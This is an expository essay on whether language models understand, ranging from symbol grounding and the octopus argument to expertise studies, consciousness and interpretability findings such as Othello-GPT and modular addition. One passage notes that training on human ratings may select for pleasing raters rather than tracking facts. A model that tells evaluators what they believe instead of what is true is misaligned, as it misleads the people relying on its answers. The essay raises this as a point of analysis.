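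Harnad thought that some words had to get their meaning through the senses, and that others could then be defined in terms of them. Someone who has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise a zebra on first seeing one. Doctors learn most medical vocabulary through descriptions like this. No doctor has seen an antibody with the naked eye, and most know the thyroid's hormones as numbers on a blood test. So on Harnad's view, people can understand things they have never encountered, as long as the descriptions rest on things they have. As Millière and Buckner explain, a model trained only on text appears to be limited to defining words with other words.

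Emily Bender and Alexander Koller developed this worry into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They treat meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent that goes with it. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants opened. Text contains expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn how the two are paired.

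They illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A says. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

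The octopus handles small talk well because it has overheard plenty of it. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is and could not pick one out of a pile of objects. A reply like "Great idea!" may still satisfy A, because B used to say that in response to good news and A will read a sensible meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus cannot help, because B never said anything it could adapt to this situation.

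Bender and Koller also gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were no help either. Current models answer it easily. They were trained on what many people wrote about bears and sticks, while the octopus only overheard two islanders. The story involves two claims. The first, that a learner restricted to text will sooner or later give itself away, now looks much weaker than it did in 2020. The second is that the learner's words are not about bears, however good its advice. Better advice does not refute this second claim, but it does mean the claim needs a separate argument.

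### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Hilary Putnam's example of an ant, which the Harvard Gazette describes, seems to suggest that understanding needs contact with the world. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn him, since it knows nothing of Churchill. Perhaps a model's sentences about the thyroid are likewise just patterns that readers find meaningful.

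Unlike the ant's path, which had nothing to do with Churchill, what models write about thyroid glands has a lot to do with the glands themselves. Doctors examined the glands and wrote down what they found, and the models learned from that writing. According to a theory that Putnam and Saul Kripke developed, this sort of history can be enough for a word to refer to something. People today can talk about Napoleon because they got the name from others, in a chain that goes back to people who met him. Even a speaker who knows almost nothing about Napoleon, or is badly wrong about him, can still refer to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's words could refer in the same way, as long as the model counts as part of the community that uses them.

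Whether a model counts is disputed. In Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and models may have no intentions. Millière and Buckner survey several replies. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue the patterns of past usage. Pepp drops the requirement because children and people who speak involuntarily can also pass on a name. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to a cultural technology whose output inherits meaning from the human text behind it. They also raise a problem for their own view. Models can make up names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and those names have no earlier use to inherit meaning from.

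Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument does not establish much understanding, because a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. A patient who has just heard the words "Graves' disease" for the first time can ask what Graves' disease is, and the question is about Graves' disease. Borrowed reference may answer Searle's question of what makes the symbols about a thyroid gland. But it gives the model no more understanding than that patient has, and any further understanding has to come from something other than reference.

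In another reply, Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts rather than from reference, and that text contains plenty of evidence about those roles. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is no obvious object to point at in either case. Their account fits "perpetual motion machine" better than "coconut", which refers to an object people can point at.

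### What training selects for

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a different approach in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They start from the idea that a state inside a system represents something only if it can get that thing wrong. For example, flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state meant "whatever sets it off", it could never be mistaken. Many philosophers say that it means "fly" because evolution selected it for the job of catching flies, so responding to a bee is an error. Learning can select states for a job too.

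Predicting the next word is a task about text, so training a model to do it does not obviously give any of its internal states the function of tracking thyroids. Mollo and Millière argue that posttraining can give states this kind of function. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, training favours internal states that help to produce true answers. Those states then have the function of representing the world accurately, and they malfunction when they misrepresent it.

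This answer is attractive because it allows a model to be mistaken about glands and not just about words. But the people ranking the answers can only reward what they *believe* is true, so a state that helps to please them might have the function of pleasing them rather than of tracking the facts. The two functions favor different answers where the raters know less than they think. Training against checks that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a piece of code runs, should give a firmer link to the world in subjects where such checks exist.

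### Models with cameras and tools

Many current models take in photographs, run code and search the web, so they are not in the octopus's position. A model that can find the bulging eyes in a photograph of a patient can match words to what they refer to, which the octopus could not do with "coconut". Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems trained on form alone, and allowed that a system might learn meaning if its data also included something to ground it.

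*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes further links of this kind. An image classifier that labels a picture "class 949" may have no word for strawberries, but its training pictures showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Tools can give a model more direct contact with the world, though how much depends on the tool. A web search mostly returns more text, while a program that crashes shows the model that it was wrong, and no author chose that result.

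A camera would not change Searle's mind, since he regards its images as more symbols. Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for internal states to represent the world. If posttraining on text can give internal states that function, a model doesn't need a camera, and a model with a camera would still lack the function if its training never selected for it. That seems right for representing a gland. But a camera and tools also let a model check a belief against a case that nobody has written up, which matters separately.

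Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found that language models differ from people in how they associate abstract words with experience, and that training on images did not close the gap. They gave 21 models the instructions from an experiment in which people had listed the properties or situations that came to mind for 293 words like "justice". They then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor, emotional, social, and verbal association. The models produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions. The researchers also measured how well each model matched people on which words evoked which kinds of answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the best model scored 0.38, while two groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other. Larger models did not reliably do better.

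The models did far better when asked directly to rate words on 14 dimensions, including colour, coming within about 0.1 of the human level. So they have much of the information but don't produce it unprompted. This is good evidence that models and people differ in their first associations, but weaker evidence about understanding, because a lawyer who hears "justice" and thinks of "court" does not understand justice less than one who thinks of anger.

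Research on the brain gives the critics somewhat better support. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue that the brain's language areas understand only shallowly. These areas respond as strongly to well-formed nonsense as to plausible sentences, and severe damage to them can leave a person's grasp of concepts intact. They hypothesize that deep understanding happens when the language areas send information to other regions, which build models of objects, places and other people's minds or draw on perception and movement. They compare the language areas to early text-only models such as GPT-2.

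The evidence that understanding a sentence always involves the senses is mixed, though. Some of the original findings depend heavily on the task, and others have failed to replicate. Several of the regions that Casto and colleagues list are also not sensory. If Casto and colleagues are right, a system that only tracked how people talk would be missing something important, but that might be an internal model of the situation, which need not involve eyes or hands.

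### Talking like a specialist and working as one

People who learn a subject almost entirely through conversation offer a way to test how much practical contact a specialist's understanding requires. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. Collins (2016) writes in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that he talked physics with them over coffee and dinner and did "a pretty good job of it". But he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus.

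Collins had what he calls *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about a specialism as its practitioners do. The practitioners also have *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone can come to understand a practice through its language alone, well enough to make sound technical judgements. They mean long immersion in the talk of people who do the work, not learning definitions, and they count much of what is learned this way as tacit.

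The idea began in an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, who was severely disabled from birth yet spoke fluently, and whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had treated. Collins thought both were partly right. In his view, a community can develop the language of a practice only if its members have bodies that can do the practice, but an individual may be able to learn that language without such a body. For example, a community of creatures whose knees did not bend like ours would never have come up with our word "chair", but one of them could learn it if brought up among people who sit.

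Collins and Evans go further and conjecture that the best interactional expert is indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They admit that Sacks's account of Madeleine is not reliable evidence for this, since he was writing for another purpose. So they test it with versions of Turing's imitation game in which all the players are human. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, presumably because blind people spend their lives among sighted people who talk about what they see.

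Collins played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field answered them by email. Nine more then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked him as the physicist. The conditions helped him, because Collins and Evans report that the rules banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and that somebody edited out obvious signs of style.

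In 2015, when Collins had been seeing less of the physicists and feared that his knowledge had faded, he tried a more demanding version. A physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. Collins answered them, along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists and astronomers from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the shuffled answers from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32. The average totals were:

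| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew the work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew the work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins just below their own colleagues and well above professional physicists from other fields. The two social scientists who did not know the field could hardly tell anyone apart, and gave Collins the top mark. A judgment that a person or a chatbot talks like an expert is only worth something if the judge is close to being an expert too.

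Collins also learned that he had made a mistake on a question about why a detector might go underground. He marked the physicists down because he thought the main reason was the changing gravitational pull of the air as wind moves it. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but the physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins had missed the conversations in which physicists changed their minds.

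These are small tests of one exceptional person, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can understand a practice without taking part in it, unless the physicists' questions were too easy to reveal what Collins lacked. They do not show that a system could understand a subject without any contact with the world, because Collins had seen mirrors and felt the wind long before he met a physicist. Such experience had already given him basic concepts like "horse" and "stripes" in Harnad's example.

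In some fields, language models are also more than interactional experts. Collins could discuss the field he studied but not do its calculations, whereas leading models now solve advanced competition problems in mathematics that need step-by-step proofs. In mathematics, talking about the subject is almost the same as doing it, so a system that handles symbols well enough can contribute. The two are further apart in medicine, where a model can discuss an enlarged thyroid as well as a surgeon without being able to feel or remove one.

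Collins himself thinks models lack something else, membership of the group. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) draws on an earlier survey in which Collins showed gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking their methods, written by a physics professor and perfectly professional in appearance. The physicists decided not to study it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style struck them as that of a crank. Collins and Thorne say that scientists learn this kind of judgement mostly by talking in small groups, which models cannot join. In 2015 Collins found that the automatic screening on the main preprint server for physics, where researchers post papers before publication, let through a paper that the whole field was ignoring.

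A model could learn some of these warning signs from text, as Collins and Thorne allow, and Collins has published a list of them. Their better point is that new unwritten judgements keep forming at the edge of a field while the older ones are being published. But that point is about access to the conversations where those judgements form. Collins and Thorne accept that speech technology could soon let a model listen in, although they think it would also need something like a physicist's training to make sense of what it heard. If lack of access is the problem, models have a gap in their knowledge of the newest research, and a human expert who works alone has a similar one.

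### A chatbot without experience

Nothing so far has required a system to feel anything. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, suspect that many people who deny that language models understand are really thinking about consciousness, meaning subjective experience. They adapt a thought experiment about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people that behave just like them but have no experiences. A zombie that steps on a nail would shout and hop about without feeling any pain.

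Their version is a chatbot called Z. It runs on ordinary hardware and does nothing except mathematical operations on its input. Anyone can inspect its code, its training data and its numerical settings. It excels on every existing test of language and will excel on any test that anyone thinks of later, and it seems to have no experiences. Goldstein and Stanovsky ask readers whether Z understands, and they offer a definition for each answer:

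- A system *functionally understands* a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert.
- A system *consciously understands* a task if it functionally understands the task and is also conscious.

Readers who say that Z understands are using the first definition, and those who deny it are using the second. Neither is very satisfactory. Goldstein and Stanovsky accept that a chess engine understands chess under the first definition. But the engine need not be able to explain any of its moves, so this is less than functional understanding of a whole subject. The second definition has a stranger result, because it requires the system to be conscious, but not of anything related to the task. If Z acquired a faint, constant sensation of humming and nothing else changed, it would consciously understand thyroid disease and everything else it was good at. People who think consciousness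 matters to understanding presumably mean that the experience has to be involved in grasping the subject.

Goldstein and Stanovsky also consider the reply that whether Z understands depends on how Z works. They answer that neither a list like Block's nor a superficial trick could pass every test on real hardware. This rules out those two designs, but it does not show that the remaining dispute is about consciousness. Someone who follows Harnad might say that Z's words lack grounding without taking any view about Z's experiences.

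### Whether grasping is an experience

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), the philosopher David Bourget connects grasping more closely with experience. A person who sees no colours can believe, on good authority, that ripe tomatoes are red, but Bourget says they do not fully grasp what they believe. One explanation is that they cannot draw the right conclusions from it, but Bourget prefers the explanation that they lack the relevant experience. He argues that grasping a claim is at least partly a matter of what it is like to think it.

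This view has some merit. Chen and colleagues give the example of learning that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and then seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Seeing the objects seems to add something to knowing the number, and perhaps only a conscious being could grasp what it adds. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes early imitation games in which people fully fluent in a group's language were indistinguishable in conversation from those with the practical experience. Colour-blind people were among those tested. If a colour-blind person can say all the right things about red and still fail to grasp something about it, then grasping cannot consist of saying the right things.

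But the colour-blind person doesn't know what red looks like, which is itself an experience, and understanding an experience might require having it. Chen and colleagues mention a mother who tells her 13-year-old that she does not know what love is, and people say similar things about grief. Understanding why an overactive thyroid speeds up the pulse does not obviously require a comparable experience. The peppercorn may also help because it lets people estimate things they couldn't estimate from the number alone.

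The main argument against Bourget is that much skilled thinking is not conscious. Fluent speakers follow grammar rules they have never noticed. An experienced doctor may suspect Graves' disease as a patient walks in, before she can say why. She still understands thyroid disease during dreamless sleep. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the brain's visual areas, say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can guess where an object is far more often than chance.

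These cases show that people can sometimes use their understanding without conscious experience, but not that a mind could understand without ever having had any. People with blindsight rarely act on what they cannot consciously see unless somebody asks them to guess, and the doctor was awake when she learned her medicine. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be the only way to build a good internal model of something like love, but that the understanding consists of the model. On this view, a system that got an equally good model another way would understand equally well. For a subject like thyroid physiology, this seems more plausible than treating experience as part of the understanding.

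### Consciousness and moral status

Consciousness also matters for moral status, which has little to do with how well anyone understands medicine. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, rather than whether they could reason or talk. Many philosophers still treat the capacity for suffering as enough for moral status, but disagree about whether it is necessary.

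Reliability is separate from moral status. A mouse has a claim to decent treatment because it can suffer, even though it knows nothing about thyroids. Z would be an excellent adviser, but if it has no experiences, then on Bentham's view nobody could wrong it by switching it off. A patient deciding whether to trust Z's diagnosis can compare its past diagnoses with what those patients turned out to have. That record would be just as good if Z were conscious, and it would not show whether Z was conscious.

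Finding that out would be much harder. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or way of measuring it. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest drawing on research on the patterns of brain activity that accompany consciousness, but researchers identified those patterns in living creatures, and it is unclear which of them should carry over to a computer. A model's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who had them. Z's competence would be evidence that it is conscious only if performing that well required consciousness, a possibility Goldstein and Stanovsky discuss.

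## What happens inside a model when it gives an expert answer?

Nobody knows how to measure whether a model has experiences, but researchers can record every number it computes while answering a question. They can also change some of those numbers and ask the question again, which they can't do with a doctor's brain. Finding out what the numbers mean is much harder, because they result from training and no programmer labelled them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that traces which computations inside a network produce its outputs. It matters most for the view that understanding a subject requires an internal model of it, because that view is about what happens inside the network.

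A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons combines this information and adds associations learned in training. Each layer adds its results to the numbers already in the lists. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

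### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort researchers' findings into three tiers of understanding. A model has a concept when a single internal pattern represents a thing across the many forms it appears in. It grasps facts when it connects concepts the way they are connected in the world. It grasps a principle when it has a compact procedure that generates a family of facts.

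Researchers can't read concepts off single neurons, because each neuron takes part in many concepts. Models seem to represent a concept as a direction in the space of all of a layer's values, and to fit in more directions than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company released in 2024. The autoencoder rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, or *features*, matched things that people have words for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

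The researchers checked this feature in three ways. They found that it responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, to paraphrases and to pictures. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, and weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. If it had responded just as strongly to those, it might have stood for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

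The last check matters because any network that predicts text well will contain patterns that correlate with things in the world, and some of these may not affect its answers. But no ordinary question pushes the feature to ten times its maximum, so the experiment shows that the feature can control an answer, but is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on it. Researchers also disagree about how faithfully sparse autoencoders describe a model, since the autoencoders sometimes split one concept into several features or pick up statistical artefacts.

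### Facts: a board the model never saw

A model stores some facts as fixed connections between features. In the simplest case, the feature for Michael Jordan activates the feature for basketball, which lets the model identify his sport. Beckmann and Queloz give a more demanding example, Othello-GPT, a small language model that must track facts that change with every move in a board game.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore does not directly show who holds a square. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on such lists, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves, even in games that followed an opening the researchers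 had left out of training. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, researchers used *probes*. A probe is a small separate model that tries to read some fact from a network's internal values. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

where **x** is the list of internal values, and the probe learns **w** and *b* from labelled examples. A positive score means that the fact holds. Linear probes did badly at reading which squares were black and which were white. More flexible probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, but a sceptic could say that the board was then only recoverable from the network, as a jet stream is from a climate model that has no variable for it. Neel Nanda and colleagues later tried "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white. Linear probes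 then read every square almost perfectly. This makes sense for a network that has to predict moves for both players.

The researchers also edited the model's internal values to change a disc on the board, but left the list of moves alone. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Freeborn notes that this worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. A model that only recalled parts of past games should not be able to do that.

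### Principles: adding on a clock with 113 hours

On a clock, five hours after nine is two, because the count starts again at twelve. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a single-layer network that had learned modular addition on a clock with 113 positions, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A network could store every answer, much like Block's list machine, or it could find the rule. The researchers trained it on some of the sums and tested it on the rest. This distinguishes the two possibilities, because a stored table doesn't help with sums that aren't in it.

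The network soon memorised the training sums, getting them all right while doing badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network, training it on 60 per cent of the sums, and saw the same jump.

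Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that the network had found. It treats each number *a* as an angle on a circle, θ<sub>a</sub> = 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does using standard trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

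$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

For 55 + 71, the total is 126, which is the same point on the circle as 13, so the count starts again without any extra step. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by how close it is to that point:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

One circle isn't enough to give a clear winner. If *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores almost as well as 13, because the two are next to each other. On a faster circle, 14 does badly, but some more distant number does almost as well as 13. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only the right answer does well on all of them. Two circles, with values of *k* chosen here for illustration, are enough to show the effect:

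| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | Circle with *k* = 1 | Circle with *k* = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

The researchers also traced how the rule replaced the table. At different stages of training, they switched off either the parts of the network that carried out the rule or everything else, and measured what the network could still do. The network memorised first, then built the rule while it still had the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. The training procedure encouraged this by penalising large numerical settings, so keeping a big table incurred a larger penalty. Without the penalty, such networks can go on memorising indefinitely. Replacing the table with a rule is the kind of compression that Wilkenfeld and others connect with understanding.

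That result is several years old and comes from a network that could only add on one clock. In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported a related finding about Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta. As Queloz and Beckmann describe it, the model uses the same 28 neurons and the same procedure for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. Its circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. The researchers had expected it to use a separate circle with twelve positions for months.

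### A diagnosis in two steps

Medicine has few rules as simple as addition, so a model's medical knowledge probably consists mostly of connections between facts. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced some of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a case that Queloz and Beckmann discuss at length. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to check for. Its top answer was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine.

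Both answers point to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. The model might have produced them only because it had learned that words like "pregnant" and "headache" often appear near "visual disturbances". Or it might have identified the disease first and then recalled its other symptoms, as a doctor would.

To tell these routes apart, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation using units, called features, that mostly stand for one concept each. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, then reduced the resulting diagram from millions of links to the most important ones. In the diagram, the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. They also activated features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder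 and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

This is good evidence that the model formed a diagnosis, in a functional sense, before it named a symptom. It is weaker evidence that the model understands preeclampsia. The diagram links symptoms to the disease and the disease to further symptoms, and a student could memorize both kinds of link from a textbook without knowing why the disease affects eyesight. The doctor who understood Graves' disease could say which symptoms came from the thyroid and which from the immune disorder, and the diagram doesn't show the model making that kind of distinction. The diagram also covers only one prompt, and it is approximate because it leaves part of the computation unexplained.

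### Good orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict very well without finding the law that explains its predictions. Keyon Vafa, who regards a stable but flexible world model as the mark of understanding, tested for this with Chang and colleagues in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of each planet and its sun at regular intervals. They then trained a network of the same type as a language model to predict the next positions, and it did so accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen.

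To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton or only as far as Kepler, the researchers gave it a new task. They trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. A network that had already organised its predictions around Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn this, because the force depends in a simple way on the masses and the distance between them:

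$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got one that made no physical sense, and different formulas for different parts of the data. They concluded that the network had learned separate tricks for different tasks.

Their tests also cast doubt on how much networks like Othello-GPT gain from tracking the board. The researchers gave each board position an arbitrary label, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same position. Networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the position itself. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because a network can track the board and use it to choose moves, but rely on something simpler when it learns a new task from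 a few examples.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure of Vafa's orbit network to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other and learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues mapped a circular orbit using the network's representation of positions, the circle broke up into four blurred clouds. A network that can't locate the planet accurately can't calculate its distance from the sun, or the force that depends on that distance.

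Liu and colleagues then gave networks plain numerical coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get something like Newton's account, the researchers also had to limit how far back a network could look. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on its last two, if the time step Δ*t* is short:

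$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) - \Delta t^2\, \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}(t)}{|\mathbf{r}(t)|^3}$$

The first two terms keep the planet moving in a straight line at its current speed, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve, but one given only the last few positions has to use the force. Liu and colleagues found representations of the force inside networks of the second kind.

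So networks of this type can learn Newton's account, but accurate prediction does not guarantee that they will. The researchers' changes were simple and general, but they chose them knowing which law they wanted the network to find, and a scientist exploring a new field would not know that. Vafa's test is also strict enough that Kepler would have failed it, since he had no inverse-square law, although he understood a good deal about orbits. The blurred positions are stronger evidence against the original network, because they suggest that it lacked even Kepler's geometry.

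### Many mechanisms at once

Even when a model contains a good procedure, it usually has cruder ones too. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway to estimate that the answer is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Other models have arithmetic tricks that work only for certain ranges of numbers. Othello-GPT has simple rules for particular squares, and it seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board towards the end of a game, when shortcuts are enough.

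A model's answer can also come entirely from a crude mechanism. In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews reliably as positive or negative, but it relied partly on the actors' names. Substituting the name of an actor whose films usually got the opposite kind of review often reversed the classification. In another, researchers found a circuit that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones. Other mechanisms, which responded to whether the statements were plausible, often outweighed it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruits.

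In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by identifying which of a model's numerical settings mattered for many different inputs and which mattered for only a few. Removing the second group largely stopped the model from reciting text word for word and from answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. A single model can therefore resemble both the memorising doctor and the doctor who understands.

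### Fractured understanding or many voices

Freeborn calls the result *fractured understanding*. He argues that networks often capture real patterns, but in separate pieces that each work in their own area and give each other little support. He borrows a comparison from the philosophy of science between unified theories and what Ioannis Votsis calls "monstrous" ones. In a unified theory like Newton's, evidence about cannonballs also supports what the theory implies about planets, while in a monstrous theory each claim rests only on its own evidence. A network that has memorised its sums is monstrous in this sense, because one correct answer is no reason to expect another, but once it has found the rule, each correct answer is evidence about the others.

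Freeborn thinks fractures are common partly because training rewards accurate answers on the examples, and many patchworks give accurate answers. Networks also often represent a subject in terms that don't suit it. Freeborn shows this with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A network that learned the planet's position in the sky directly from the date could fill in the gaps between observations, but it had learned no orbit that it could extend beyond them. When he made the system describe the orbit as an ellipse, it estimated how far the orbit departs from a circle at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn built the ellipse into the system, however, so much of the credit for this result belongs to Kepler, who discovered that Mars's orbit is elliptical.

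Queloz and Beckmann object that "fractured" suggests something that was once whole has broken. They prefer *polyphonic*, a word for music with several independent voices, and compare a model to a jury whose members vary greatly in ability. They argue that the variety can be useful. When researchers suppressed one component that GPT-2 used to fill in a missing name, later components made up for it. Another team ran twenty searches for the circuit behind one of GPT-2's abilities and found several circuits, with little overlap, that could each produce the ability. Crude mechanisms can also be part of a sound method, as when a model adds 36 and 59. *Mechanistic Indicators*, by the same two philosophers, is less hopeful, concluding that shallow mechanisms surrounding a model's understanding make the model less trustworthy than a more unified mind.

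The two readings predict different results when a doctor asks a model about an unusual thyroid case. If Freeborn is right, the model's success with ordinary cases is weak evidence about this one, because a different piece may have to handle it, or the model may have no suitable piece. The model should be reliable in familiar territory and fail suddenly at its edges. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, the model may contain everything it needs and still get the answer wrong, or get it right through a poor mechanism. The right mechanism might stay inactive, start from a garbled version of the case, be overridden by worse mechanisms, or need more steps than the model has before it must answer. Errors would then be more scattered, and rephrasing the question or allowing the model more steps might fix some of them.

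There is evidence for both readings. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan, and its mistakes implied streets that could not exist. They concluded that it had not learned the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the network and traced the mistakes to the part that tracked the taxi's location, which became unreliable on detours and long trips. Some models also fail at balancing brackets even though they contain mechanisms that do it well, and strengthening those mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. These cases fit Queloz and Beckmann's reading, but the orbit network fits Freeborn's better because it never had an accurate representation of position to use.

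This difference matters to a developer, who could repair the taxi network by improving how it uses its map but would have to train the orbit network differently. It helps the doctor less, because she sees only a wrong answer and can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Either way, she should trust the model more where it has succeeded on cases that need the same knowledge as hers, and be careful about treating a good explanation of thyroid disease as proof that the model can diagnose the disease.

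### From small models to current ones

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by current standards. The addition network had one layer, and even the Claude and Llama models came out in 2024. The positive findings apply to newer models mainly as proof of what is possible. If a one-layer network can replace a table with a rule, nothing about this kind of network prevents larger ones from doing so. Some direct evidence also suggests that such findings extend to larger models. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained several larger and more recent language models on Othello and found that they formed very similar internal boards.

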